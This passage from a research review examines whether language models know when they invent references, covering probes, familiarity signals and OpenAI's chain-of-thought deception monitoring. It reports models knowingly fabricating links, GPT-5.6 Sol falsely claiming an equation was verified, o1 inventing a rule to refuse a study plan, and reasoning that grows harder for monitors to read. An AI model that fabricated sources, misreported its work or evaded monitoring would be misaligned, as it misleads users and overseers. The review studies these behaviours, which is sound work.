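Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and three other models answered thousands of detailed questions. About 1,000 of the prompts asked for references throughout the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web for each name, date or citation and labelled it as supported or not. A probe scores every token, and an item's score is the highest among its tokens. For a wrong birth year such as "2002", the evidence may appear only on the final digits.

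The researchers compared their probes with measures of the model's uncertainty. Perplexity measures how unlikely the chosen token was, and token entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. They sampled ten continuations from just before the item to compute semantic entropy. The table gives the AUCs on the question set that includes the requests for references.

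| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.708 | 0.676 |
| Token entropy | 0.730 | 0.739 |
| Perplexity | 0.747 | 0.731 |
| Linear probe | 0.868 | 0.894 |
| Probe with adapted model | 0.904 | 0.927 |

The probes clearly beat the uncertainty measures. For the last row, the researchers trained small changes to the model's weights together with the probe. This improves detection but also changes the states that the probe reads, so the linear probe better shows what the original model's states contain. The linear probe on the 70B model caught 70% of the invented items and wrongly flagged 10% of the supported ones. A flag therefore makes the odds that an item is invented seven times higher, and most flags are correct when more than one item in eight is invented.

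The paper has no separate result for citations. The researchers broke down the 8B model's results by type of item, using software that recognises categories such as people, dates and organisations, but not citations. The AUCs were broadly similar across categories. Some of the labelled items were parts of references, such as "Bissell & Labarge, 2005" and a journal name with volume and page numbers. The overall AUCs suggest that the probes would work on references, but a probe could have a high overall AUC and still do poorly on paper titles.

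The labels are also imperfect. A human checker agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 items. In a test on rewritten Wikipedia passages with 904 planted errors, Claude caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unaltered items.

This probe runs during generation, so it comes closer to tracking the model's state as it writes than Chen and colleagues' probe, which ran on finished references. But it still reads each token only after the model has chosen it, so when the score rises on the last digits of a made-up page range, the model has already written them. The signal would be early enough to stop the answer or add a warning, but it does not show that the model could have avoided the error.

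Obeso and colleagues also tested whether a probe works on text that a different model wrote. They ran each model's answers through the other models and applied those models' probes. The AUCs were usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of those from applying a model's probe to its own answers. The researchers conclude that the probes mostly detect features of factuality that the models share.

This is probably the study's most important result on whether a model knows its own fabrications. If another model can detect a fabrication nearly as well from the finished text, most of the signal does not depend on having written it. The signal could come from the reading model's own knowledge of the subject. Probes on larger models did better on every model's answers, which fits this explanation, although the larger models' adaptations also had more weights to train. A plain text classifier without such knowledge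 might do worse, but the researchers did not report one.

The researchers also asked the models directly, in the same conversation, whether a given sentence from their answer contained a hallucination. The AUCs were 0.81 to 0.89 on short trivia answers but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers, and training the models to answer this question helped only slightly. They used the same conversation because it worked best of the formats they tried. But a complete reference makes sense without its context, unlike many sentences from a long answer, so there is still a case for asking about references in a fresh session.

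Finally, they tested software that stops an answer and outputs a refusal whenever a token's score passes a threshold. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B attempted 76.1% of the questions without the monitor and got 27.9% of those right. With the monitor, it attempted 19.1% and got 50.4% of those right. Per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from 55 to 9, but right answers also fell from 21 to 10. This shows that outside software can make use of the signal, but not that the unmonitored model uses it.

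### Reading the model before it answers

To show that a model has information about an error before making it, a probe must read the hidden state before the answer begins. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) did this for short factual questions by probing the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Its three main models had between 1.7 and 3 billion weights.

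Kazei compared the probes with classifiers that saw only the question's words and simple features such as its length, subject and expected difficulty. On Qwen3-1.7B, the probe was at most about 3 percentage points more accurate than the best of these classifiers at predicting whether the answer would be right, which is within the noise. On Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, it was 21 to 25 points more accurate on two sets of trivia questions. A probe trained on one set of questions also kept about 81% of its advantage on others. The hidden states of some models therefore seem to contain a good deal of information about an error before the model makes it, while those of others seem to contain little beyond what the question reveals.

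Kazei also tested whether the model uses the information the probe detects. On Qwen3-1.7B, a probe could predict whether the model would refuse a question or answer it wrongly. Pushing the hidden state in the "refusal" direction made most wrong answers begin like refusals, but only about a third of them ended up as refusals. Forcing the model to start with those opening words, without pushing its hidden state, produced refusals at the same rate. Pushing in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers and left the correct answers intact. Kazei concludes that the direction controls how the answer starts, not the knowledge behind it.

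An equivalent test for references would have to read the state just before the first word of each title, because each paper in a list of five may be real or invented. It would also need a baseline that sees only the topic and the references already listed. The probes of Chen and colleagues, Naboulsi, and Obeso and colleagues read the tokens of the reference itself, so they don't show whether a model's hidden state gives any sign, before it starts writing a title, that the title will be invented.

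## Whether the signal tracks falsehood or unfamiliarity

Existence questions, author-agreement checks and probes can all separate many fabricated references from real ones, and there are two ways to explain this. The model may represent something like "this reference is invented" (the truth reading), or it may register only whether it is recalling something from training (the familiarity reading). On the familiarity reading, an invented reference stands out because there is nothing to recall. A model with only this signal has no information that a reference is false, and would react the same way to a real paper it had never learned.

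### What each reading predicts

The table shows how the signal should classify four kinds of reference under each reading.

| Reference | Truth reading | Familiarity reading |
|---|---|---|
| Famous real paper | Real | Real |
| Obscure real paper | Real | Fabricated |
| Invented title unlike any other | Fabricated | Fabricated |
| Invented title close to a famous one | Fabricated | Real |

The falsehood and unfamiliarity readings predict different results for obscure real papers, such as the one on separation logic whose authors GPT-4 could not name consistently, and for fabricated references that resemble famous works, such as the operations research textbook that GPT-4 kept attributing to Hillier and Lieberman. An obscure paper is a fair test only if it appeared at least a few times in the model's training data, because a self-check can draw only on that data.

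A high AUC does not show whether the signal tracks falsehood or unfamiliarity, because most references in a typical test may be either real and familiar or fabricated and unfamiliar. Suppose the model is familiar with 80 of 100 real references, while 90 of 100 fabricated ones are unfamiliar and the other 10 resemble something famous. A signal that tracked familiarity perfectly, and nothing else, would have an AUC of 0.85, close to the 0.89 that the best probes have reached on titles and citations.

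If the signal tracks familiarity, the invented textbook will look real when the signal responds to the parts of a title and fabricated when it responds to the whole title. If it responds to the whole title, the familiarity and falsehood readings will disagree only about obscure real papers.

### Errors that come from strong associations

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the signal tracks familiarity by splitting a model's errors into two kinds. In the first, a model that has learned nothing about a person called Brenda Johnston may guess that she was born in Portland. In the second, the model may claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often appear together in its training text. The researchers expected the second kind to look like correct recall inside the model because it comes from a strong learned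 association.

The test used facts from Wikidata, a public database, about the fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth of real people. Each fact was turned into an unfinished sentence, such as "The name of the father of Barack Obama is". Two base models, Meta's Llama 3 8B and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B, each completed 12,293 sentences.

A model carries information from one token to later ones through attention. To sort the errors, the researchers blocked attention from the person's name to the last token of the prompt, where the model chooses its answer, and measured how much the probabilities of the possible next tokens changed. A large change means that the answer depended on what the model had stored about that person. They counted an error as associated if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise.

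Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors, so 16% of its errors were associated. The cut-off is strict. It is the average for correct answers, so some correct answers must fall below it, and the unassociated group probably includes errors that drew moderately on the person's name.

Associated errors were more common for well-known people, while unassociated errors were less common. The researchers used monthly Wikipedia page views to estimate how often each person appeared in the training text. Among the least-viewed people, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. Among the most-viewed, the shares were 34% and 14%, so associated errors made up 29% of all errors about that group.

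Cheang and colleagues then trained probes to separate correct answers from each kind of error, using 1,000 examples of each for training and 200 for testing. They compared the probes with simpler measures. These are the AUCs for Llama:

| Method | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.93 | 0.69 |
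| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Agreement between five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Mistral showed the same pattern. Page views for a person contain no information from the model, but they detect unassociated errors almost as well as probes of the model's hidden states. We would expect this if the probes mostly detect how much the model learned about the person.

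Probes trained specifically to distinguish associated errors from correct answers did only somewhat better than guessing, even though this was a fair test for a truth signal. Even the 0.69 may not reflect truth, because every associated error depended strongly on the name and many correct answers did not, so a probe could separate some pairs by this difference alone.

If the last-token probes had the same AUC for each type of error on Llama's natural mixture of errors, their overall AUC would be about 0.89 (84% of errors at 0.93 and 16% at 0.69). A high average can hide a group of errors that the probe detects poorly.

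The researchers chose the associated errors for their dependence on attention from the name, so the dependence these errors share with correct answers is partly built into the design. They acknowledge this, and point out that corrupting the hidden states of the name also strongly affected both groups. That is weaker evidence of similarity than it seems, because information in the name reaches the answer mainly through the same attention.

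### Training the model to refuse

The researchers also tested whether a model can learn to use the signal. They trained Llama on 1,000 unassociated errors, with each wrong answer replaced by a refusal, and on 1,000 correct answers left unchanged. Among questions not used in training, the model refused 82% of those it had previously answered with an unassociated error.

It also refused 28% of the questions that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. These rates are nearly the same, so the training did not teach the model to tell associated errors from correct answers. It had learned to refuse when it could recall little about the person.

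When the researchers trained the model to refuse associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new ones. They attribute this to how the hidden states are distributed. The last-token states for unassociated errors cluster together because they carry little information about the particular person and mostly reflect the wording of the question. The states for associated errors are as spread out as those for correct answers, so the model has no common pattern to learn.

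### How far this carries over to references

None of these questions concerned references. The closest equivalent is asking who wrote a given title, where the title stands for the person's name and the author list for the father or spouse. The AUCs for agreement between sampled answers, 0.84 and 0.62, are consistent with the author-agreement check catching most invented titles but missing those that suggest particular people.

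The comparison is less exact when a model writes a title from scratch, because the prompt supplies only a topic and the model makes up the subject itself. Researchers could block attention from the topic words, but every relevant title depends on the topic, whether or not the paper exists. The intervention might therefore classify nearly all fabricated titles as associated, and it is unclear whether those titles would be hard to detect.

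Fabricated references are probably also easier to detect than associated errors about people because an invented title has no record of its own in the training text. A signal that responds to the whole title could still flag it. Every person in the experiment was real, so an associated error was a false claim about someone familiar. The equivalent for references is a real paper with made-up coauthors. Topaz and colleagues found that models differ greatly in how often they name the correct authors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied verifiable biomedical references about as often as Claude Opus 4.6, but named the correct authors less than half as often.

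The 16% share of associated errors is also specific to these questions. In the 2023 samples from GPT-4 and ChatGPT, hardly any fabricated titles had identical authors in every session, so strong associations between invented titles and particular authors may be rare. The numbers would probably differ for references, but it is probably still true that a signal can be good at detecting gaps in the model's memory and poor at detecting confident mistakes.

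### Signals for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a familiarity signal without training a probe for it. They used sparse autoencoders, which represent a hidden state as the sum of a few patterns, called latents, from a large dictionary. Many latents have a recognisable meaning.

The researchers asked two Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some latents were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, and the same latents separated the two in all four categories. The separation was clearest in the middle layers.

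Their examples include invented names that resemble famous ones. In Gemma 2 2B, the latent for known names was active on the film "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", while the latent for unknown names was active on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Changing one word was enough to activate the latent for unknown names, so the model responded to the whole name and not only to its parts. This is the best sign that a familiarity signal could catch an invented title that resembles a real one.

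However, these are a few chosen examples, and their titles are short and extremely well known. Changes to an academic title can be less obvious. The title of the invented operations research textbook is the whole real title plus three words that would suit any book on the subject.

The researchers also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. On these songs, the unknown-name latents were active more often and the known-name latents less often. The songs are real, so this result fits the view that the latents track familiarity rather than truth. A few of the titles may have appeared in the training data by coincidence.

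Gemma's chat version uses the signal to some extent. On questions about unknown names, adding the unknown-name pattern to the hidden states made Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly every time, and removing the pattern from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. The added pattern was about twice as large as the hidden state, a drastic change. The effects were smaller in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Adding the pattern for unknown names also reduced later tokens' attention to the name. In the experiment by Cheang and colleagues, weak attention to the name was characteristic of unassociated errors. Both findings suggest that when a model does not recognise a name, it passes on little information about it and then guesses.

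Recognition had less influence when the researchers asked Gemma directly whether it was sure that it knew a given film or player. Gemma leaned towards yes even for unknown names, and strengthening the latents moved the answer only slightly. A model asked whether a reference exists could likewise say yes to a title that its hidden states mark as unfamiliar.

In 2025, Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in its chat model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a conversation with a user, a group of internal patterns is active by default and pushes the model towards replying that it cannot answer. Patterns for known names and known answers suppress that group. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it had no record of him. When the researchers strengthened the known-name patterns, it named a sport, apparently at random.

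In one of Anthropic's examples, a model was asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". The paper is real and famous, but Karpathy did not write it. When asked about a less well-known researcher, the model responded that it could not confidently name a paper.

The known-name patterns were weakly active for Karpathy, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model refuse. So the model answered because it recognised the researcher, but recognising him does not reliably indicate whether it can recall his papers. Similarly, the model could recognise a familiar topic such as "operations research" and then list books on it that do not exist.

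This example involves a wrong author, not a fabricated reference, and it comes from a handful of prompts on one model. The interventions were much stronger than the patterns' natural activity. Strengthening the unknown-name patterns did not make the model refuse a question about Michael Jordan, so the account is incomplete. The tracing followed only what influenced the answer, so it would miss a representation of "Karpathy did not write this" that had no influence.

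### The case for a truth signal

The strongest evidence that the signal tracks falsehood rather than unfamiliarity comes from comparing several answers to the same question. If every candidate names an author for the same book, the model's familiarity with the book is the same for each and cannot explain why the model ranks one higher.

Gekhman and colleagues made this comparison with about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers per question from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They scored the answers with the model's own probabilities, including the P(True) measure from the 2022 Anthropic study, and with a linear probe on the model's hidden state after it read the question and answer.

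The probe ranked correct answers above wrong ones more often than any score based on probabilities, for every model and every type of question. Its advantage averaged 40% and ranged from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

In one example, the researchers asked Gemma which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. The probe ranked both versions of the correct answer, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", above every BMW answer. Gemma's hidden states therefore contained enough information to rank the right answer above the BMW answers, even though its output followed the wrong association.

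This result need not contradict Cheang and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Cheang and colleagues read the hidden state before the model had written an answer and compared answers about different people. Gekhman and colleagues read it after the model had processed a particular answer and compared different answers to the same question. A model could have little information about whether its next answer will be wrong and still identify the right answer when given it.

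Gekhman and colleagues explain that their comparison is more demanding because a probe that sorts individual statements into true and false might succeed by detecting uncertainty, even if the model doesn't know the facts. Existing reference probes also sort items one at a time, so the same caveat applies to them.

The comparison is hard to extend to fabricated references because an invented title has no correct authors. A probe could rank candidate authors for it, but even the top one would be wrong. A model could also know who wrote a real book without being able to tell that nobody wrote an invented one. And the correct pair of book and author presumably appeared in the training data, so recognising it could itself be a kind of familiarity. The study does rule out the crude version of the familiarity reading, in which only the subject's familiarity counts.

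In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) looked for a signal, present before the model answers, of whether it will recall a specific fact. Gemma 2 2B could recall some facts but not others for 1,865 of the 3,669 names in their data, so recognising a name was not enough to predict whether the model would recall a given fact about it. A probe on the last token of the prompt separated recalled facts from forgotten ones with an AUC of about 0.90 in both Gemma 2 models. The AUC was 0.55 in the smallest model they tested, which has 70 million weights.

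This study's weakness is its labels. A fact counted as known if most of the correct answer's tokens were among the model's 500 most likely tokens, and as forgotten if most were in the bottom 30% of its vocabulary. The researchers left out the cases in between. A correct token ranked 400th would count toward a fact being known, although the model would almost never output it. The model also computes the probabilities behind these labels from its last hidden state, so the probe partly predicts the model's own output. The study shows that a model carries information about specific facts before it answers, but not that the model can tell when the answer it is about to give is false.

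In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained small models on made-up diaries with one to eight entries per person, each entry in a separate document, and asked them to recall all of a person's entries. Models that were large enough and had enough training data usually recalled the right number. Others stopped at what looked like a random point, sometimes after inventing extra entries.

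A model that stops in the right place has some information about where its memory ends. This matters for reading lists, where a model may recall two real papers on a topic and then invent three more. But the diary models were trained on thousands of complete examples (the number depended on the dataset), and the correct answer always stopped when the entries ran out. A request for five papers favours continuing, even if the model recalls only two.

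### Familiarity, likelihood and truth

A probe that seems to detect truth may instead be detecting how likely a statement is as text, since true statements tend to be more likely than false ones. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tries to separate the two with a dataset in which true statements are less likely than false ones. It gives reliance on likelihood as a possible explanation for why many truth probes fail on false statements that a model makes while playing a character. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) raises the same concern about its own probes, which work well on new sets of facts but may track coherence or likelihood instead of truth.

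*Believe It or Not* (2025) examined what a truth probe picks up when a model learns false facts through extra training. One such probe relied partly on patterns of "normalness", which counted toward truth, and of hypothetical scenarios, which counted against it. Most fabricated references look quite normal, so a probe like this could miss them. This might help explain why a general truth probe failed on citations, although that result has other explanations.

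Familiarity can also matter among statements that are all untrue. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of statement that are not true of the real world. Some came from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". Others used made-up words, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". The researchers put 100 statements of one kind at the start of a prompt and then asked 21 models about ordinary true statements.

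The models often stopped accepting more than half of the true statements they had accepted before. Statements with made-up words generally caused more of these reversals than familiar fiction. If a model sorted statements only by truth, we would expect both kinds to have the same effect. But the experiment measures how much the statements change a model's other answers, not whether the model mistakes familiar fiction for fact.

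A related effect appears when models judge whether a research question has already been studied. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) used 83 open questions built from real scientific terms, grouped by how often the terms appear together in published papers. Answers implied that someone had already studied the question in 1% of cases for nonsense combinations, 7% for far-fetched ones and 19% for plausible ones. All the questions were equally unstudied, so the increase came from how well their terms fit together. Even for plausible combinations, though, most answers avoided the mistake.

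### Obscure real works against fabricated ones

The most direct test would compare obscure real papers with fabricated ones, but experiments where a model checks its own references include few obscure papers. A model usually has to have memorised a real title to write it correctly. The real papers in Naser's audit were highly cited, and the ones Xu and colleagues saw most often across repeated requests included "U-Net", a computer vision paper. Nearly all the real references a model generates are therefore familiar to it, so a signal that tracks familiarity will usually identify them as real.

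The signal's main weakness is that it flags real papers the model never learned. This seldom matters when someone is checking references that a chatbot has just supplied, where the remaining danger is an invented reference that resembles a famous work. It matters a great deal when someone uses a model to check another person's reference list. GPT-5.1 tends to flag real papers from 2024 and 2025, as we would expect if it treated unfamiliar papers as invented.

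Those papers were often too recent for GPT-5.1 to have learned, so they cannot show what happens when a model has met a paper a few times. A better test would take real papers with few citations, all published well before the training data ended, and pair them with invented titles that closely resemble famous ones. The three possible accounts of the signal predict different AUCs:

| What the signal responds to | AUC for obscure real papers against near-famous inventions |
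|---|---|
| Whether the work exists | Well above 0.5 |
| Whether the whole title is familiar | Near 0.5 if the papers left little trace, higher if they left more |
| Whether the parts of the title are familiar | Below 0.5 |

The middle row is a problem because a sensitive signal for whole-title familiarity would be hard to distinguish from a truth signal. Familiar works that do not exist could separate the two. H. P. Lovecraft's stories describe a book called the *Necronomicon* and attribute it to Abdul Alhazred. A model has probably seen the title and its supposed author many times, along with text explaining that the book is fictional, so only a familiarity signal should treat it as real. Elsevier's made-up Van der Geer paper would be a worse test because reference lists present it as genuine, so even a model that represented truth accurately would have learned that the paper exists.

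The probe's training examples also matter. A probe trained on ordinary references can do well on them by learning familiarity alone, so its failure on the difficult cases would show only what that probe had learned. Researchers would therefore also need to train a probe on the difficult cases, as Cheang and colleagues did with associated errors, and test it on new topics. If that probe also failed, it would be much stronger evidence that the model's hidden states carry no usable signal for whether a work exists.

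## Reasoning traces that admit a reference is invented

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before the answer that the user sees. Developers train them with reinforcement learning that rewards good final answers, so the models learn which kinds of reasoning tend to produce such answers. ChatGPT shows users only a summary of the reasoning, but OpenAI can read all of it.

Reasoning traces could supply evidence that the probes of references could not, because the model writes them before the answer. If a model writes in its reasoning that it recalls no real paper on the topic and will make one up, then lists a paper as genuine in its answer, that would be a clear report failure. However, weaker remarks are easy to mistake for such an admission.

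| Remark in the reasoning | What it suggests about the reference |
|---|---|
| The model cannot look anything up | Little, because models can recall real papers without searching |
| The model is unsure that the paper exists | Doubt about this particular paper |
| The model recalls no such paper and will make one up | Awareness that the reference is invented |

### OpenAI's monitoring of o1-preview and o1

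In September 2024, OpenAI (2024) published a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, for o1-preview. OpenAI had prompted GPT-4o to read the model's reasoning and answers for about 100,000 synthetic prompts and flag deception, meaning that the model knowingly gave incorrect information or left out something crucial. OpenAI then sorted the flags by the reason GPT-4o gave for each one. In December, OpenAI (2024) published the same analysis for the full o1 model.

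| | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses monitored | 102,443 | 102,443 |
| Flagged as deceptive | 811 | 180 |
| Intentional hallucinations | 389 | 43 |
| Unintentional hallucinations | 183 | no such category |
| Overconfident answers | 18 | no such category |
| Invented policies | no such category | 91 |
| Other | 221 | 46 |

An "intentional hallucination" is a wrong or made-up answer whose reasoning contains some evidence that the model was aware of the problem. These were 0.38% of o1-preview's responses and 0.04% of o1's. According to OpenAI, they happened mainly when a prompt requested articles, websites or books that the model could not check without a search. In a separate problem, o1 invented a rule, such as a ban on helping with a university study plan, and withheld its help.

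The percentages are shares of all prompts, and OpenAI did not publish how many prompts asked for references. If 1% of prompts did, and all 389 cases concerned references, o1-preview knowingly invented something in 38% of its answers to such requests. If 10% did, the figure would be about 4%.

The ninefold drop from o1-preview to o1 doesn't show that o1 invented fewer references. Both models had a hallucination rate of 44% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, so o1 may have fabricated references about as often and commented on it less. OpenAI draws this distinction for another behaviour in its 2026 card for GPT-5.6. A monitor became better at spotting destructive actions by GPT-5.6 Sol because the model described its planned deletions more explicitly, which did not necessarily mean that the model deleted more.

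### The two printed examples

OpenAI printed one example of an invented reference in each card. The September example comes from a long conversation about brownie recipes where the user asked for more references. o1-preview wrote in its reasoning that it should give "actual or plausible links", that it could not retrieve real addresses, and that it should therefore format plausible ones. Its answer listed "Ultimate Fudgy Brownies Recipe" from the website Sally's Baking Addiction, with a link and a description, and eleven more references. OpenAI reports that none of them exist.

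The only admission in the printed reasoning is that the model could not retrieve addresses, and OpenAI claims no more than this for the example itself. The category it illustrates requires awareness that the answer is wrong, which the printed text does not show. A bracketed summary replaces part of the reasoning, so a clearer statement may have been cut.

In the December example, the user had been discussing detectors and asked for papers on the problem. OpenAI says the reasoning suggests that o1 knew it could not find or make up references, but the printed text contains no such admission. The text introduces some papers on the topics discussed and cites "X-ray optics: Focusing and collimation techniques for synchrotron radiation", by Souza and Santos, with a 2018 date and a journal, volume and page range. A bracketed note again replaces some of the reasoning, which may have contained the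 admission.

OpenAI's researchers searched briefly for that paper and did not find it, which they take as a sign it may be a hallucination. They do not report searching for the other three. The December example is therefore evidence of one probable fabrication, but its printed text is not evidence that the model knew the reference was fabricated.

### How many flags were correct

The monitor was 92% accurate on a small internal set of deceptive and honest responses from o1-preview. That figure is almost useless for estimating how many of its flags were false. If the monitor had wrongly flagged 8% of honest responses to the synthetic prompts, it would have raised more than 8,000 flags, but it raised 811. Its false-alarm rate on those prompts must have been below 0.8%, but it could have been anywhere under that limit. At 0.4%, about 400 of the 811 flags would be false. For o1, a rate of 0.1%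 would account for about 100 of the 180 flags.

Many of the flags did not involve knowing deception, according to OpenAI's sorting. In September, 404 of the 811 were unintentional hallucinations or fell under "other", which OpenAI describes as relatively harmless, such as an answer cut off by a length limit. Some of the other half could be mislabeled, because the labels are based on GPT-4o's stated reasons and OpenAI reports no hand check of the 389 cases or the 43.

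The monitor could also have missed cases. If half of the validation set was deceptive and every error was a miss, the monitor missed 16% of the deceptive responses. It would also miss any fabrication that the reasoning did not mention. So o1 may have knowingly invented something more or less often than the counts indicate.

### The dispute over the brownie links

OpenAI found it encouraging that the monitor caught only deception aimed at satisfying the user's request. One critic thought this was too generous, because a user who asks for references wants real ones. When the critic asked o1-preview in a separate conversation whether such a user would want plausible-looking or valid addresses, it answered that users generally expect valid ones. In the critic's view, o1-preview had at least failed to check its answer against the request, and more plausibly had misled the user despite understanding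 what the user wanted.

The critic also relayed a possible explanation, that much of o1's training data may have been artificial and contained invented links. If another model judged the answers without access to the internet or to the reasoning, it would reward links that looked right, and o1 could learn to produce them. OpenAI had not published enough about the training to confirm this. The critic did find that o1 would offer a proof of a claim in one conversation and a proof of its opposite in another, but a model that is bad at proofs might do the same.

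The strongest reply was that a model can know a web address without being able to look it up. Language models memorise many addresses, and Sally's Baking Addiction is a real site with many brownie recipes. The commenter also asked GPT-4o about the link, and it seemed to treat the address as real. So o1-preview may have thought its invented link was genuine. GPT-4o's acceptance is weak support for this, since models often accept invented references. Still, a model can know that it has no search tool without knowing that a particular link is false.

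The two sides then disagreed about the word "plausible". Its contrast with "actual", next to a remark about having no access, suggests the model meant links that only look real. But "plausible" can also mean reasonable, in which case the model was planning to include a sensible recipe from a well-known site. The model may also have misread a vague request as a call for a neatly formatted list. The sensible answer o1-preview gave to the critic's explicit question doesn't rule this out, because the question stated a distinction that the brownie conversation did not.

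We think the reply is right about the brownie example, because the printed words fit both interpretations. OpenAI could have tested this by checking whether remarks about having no access were more common before invented references than before real ones. If they weren't, they would not be evidence of fabrication. It could also have asked o1-preview about each link in a fresh session.

Other requests may lead to clearer admissions. Halstead and Westover report that the reasoning of o3-mini, a later and smaller OpenAI model, frequently reveals intentional deception when users make certain requests beyond its abilities. They suggest that OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written rules could explain this, but they also propose alternative explanations and experiments to distinguish between them.

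### Later monitoring figures

OpenAI later moved from synthetic prompts to conversations representative of real use. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of responses from o3, a reasoning model released earlier in 2025, and 2.1% from GPT-5's reasoning version. These figures cover every kind of deception, including false claims about completed work, so they don't show that admitted fabrication became more common after o1.

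The validation was more informative than in 2024. On an internal set of conversations, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. These rates can't be applied to ordinary use either. If half of those conversations were deceptive, the monitor wrongly flagged about 20% of the honest ones, yet it flagged only 2.1% of all GPT-5 responses. The honest conversations in the set were presumably much harder to judge than typical ones.

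In the one category of deception that became more common with GPT-5, the model decided not to cite sources although its instructions required them. OpenAI says that in many of these cases there was nothing relevant to cite. Leaving out a citation is then better than inventing one, but the model should also tell the user why it is missing.

OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 on tasks it could not complete and rewarded it for admitting this. In some of them, the researchers disabled the web-browsing tool or made it return errors, which resembles asking o1 for links it could not look up. In tests with broken browsing tools, OpenAI classed 61% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 11% of GPT-5's. This is good evidence that training can make a model more likely to report a missing tool, but it doesn't show whether the model would also admit that a paper it had cited from memory was invented.

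The 2026 cards rely on a method that Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The researchers remove the last reply from real conversations with an earlier model and have the new model write a replacement. GPT-5 then grades the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release, but the largest error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold. That error was for "calculator hacking", which first emerged in GPT-5.1 and appears to be the behaviour that OpenAI lists in the GPT-5.4 card as using the calculator tool to avoid citations.

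Two of the categories are close to fabricated references. One is "fabricated facts", whose rate seemed to rise with GPT-5.5. OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from conversations caused false positives, presumably because a name can look made up once the text it came from is gone. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI calls the overall rate very low and warns that the grader for this category is less precise than others. The other is "concealed uncertainty", whose rate fell by about 10% from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested many categories without correcting for the number of comparisons, so a change of that size could be chance.

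Both categories could include invented references mixed with other errors, so comparing either one with the 0.04% for o1 would not show whether newer models knowingly invent references more or less often.

The most explicit later case involved a calculation. GPT-5.6 Sol edited an internal research draft to state that an equation had been computed and verified. According to OpenAI's summary, which came from its monitor, the model "knew" this was false. When challenged, the model found that the script had simply assigned the expected value. The claim of awareness is more credible here than for the brownie links because the model could consult a record of its own work, whereas nothing in a conversation records that a paper does not exist.

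### Whether the reasoning can be trusted

All of these monitors assume that the written reasoning reflects what produces the answer. OpenAI called this an open research question in 2024 and has since found a case where it fails. In one test, prompts with health questions included the patient's own guess at a diagnosis. GPT-5.5's reasoning was cautious about the guess, often suggesting it might be a trap, and did not visibly use it as evidence. Yet the model was more likely to give that diagnosis than when the guess was absent. OpenAI attributes the monitor's failures on these questions to less faithful reasoning.

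The same could happen with references. A model might reason about suitable topics and formatting while composing a title from fragments, without mentioning that it is doing so. It might also include a stock remark about having no internet access that has no effect on the answer. The absence of an admission is therefore weak evidence that the model was unaware, and an admission matters only to the extent that it is connected to what the model did next.

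When researchers instructed GPT-5.5 to change the form of its reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words, it succeeded in only 0.2% of chains of thought 50,000 characters long, compared with 0.5% for GPT-5.2. This is some reassurance about deliberate concealment, because reasoning that a model can hardly control is harder to disguise. But a mismatch like the one in the health questions can occur without such control.

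OpenAI measures how well a monitor can infer a model's behaviour from its reasoning. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had similar overall scores, but in September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the decrease as substantial. If a monitor found fewer admitted fabrications in Astra's reasoning, Astra might be fabricating less, or its reasoning might be less informative.

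### Asking for a confession afterwards

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a different approach, in which a message after the answer asks the model for a confession. In it, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties or judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer, so a model that cheats can keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

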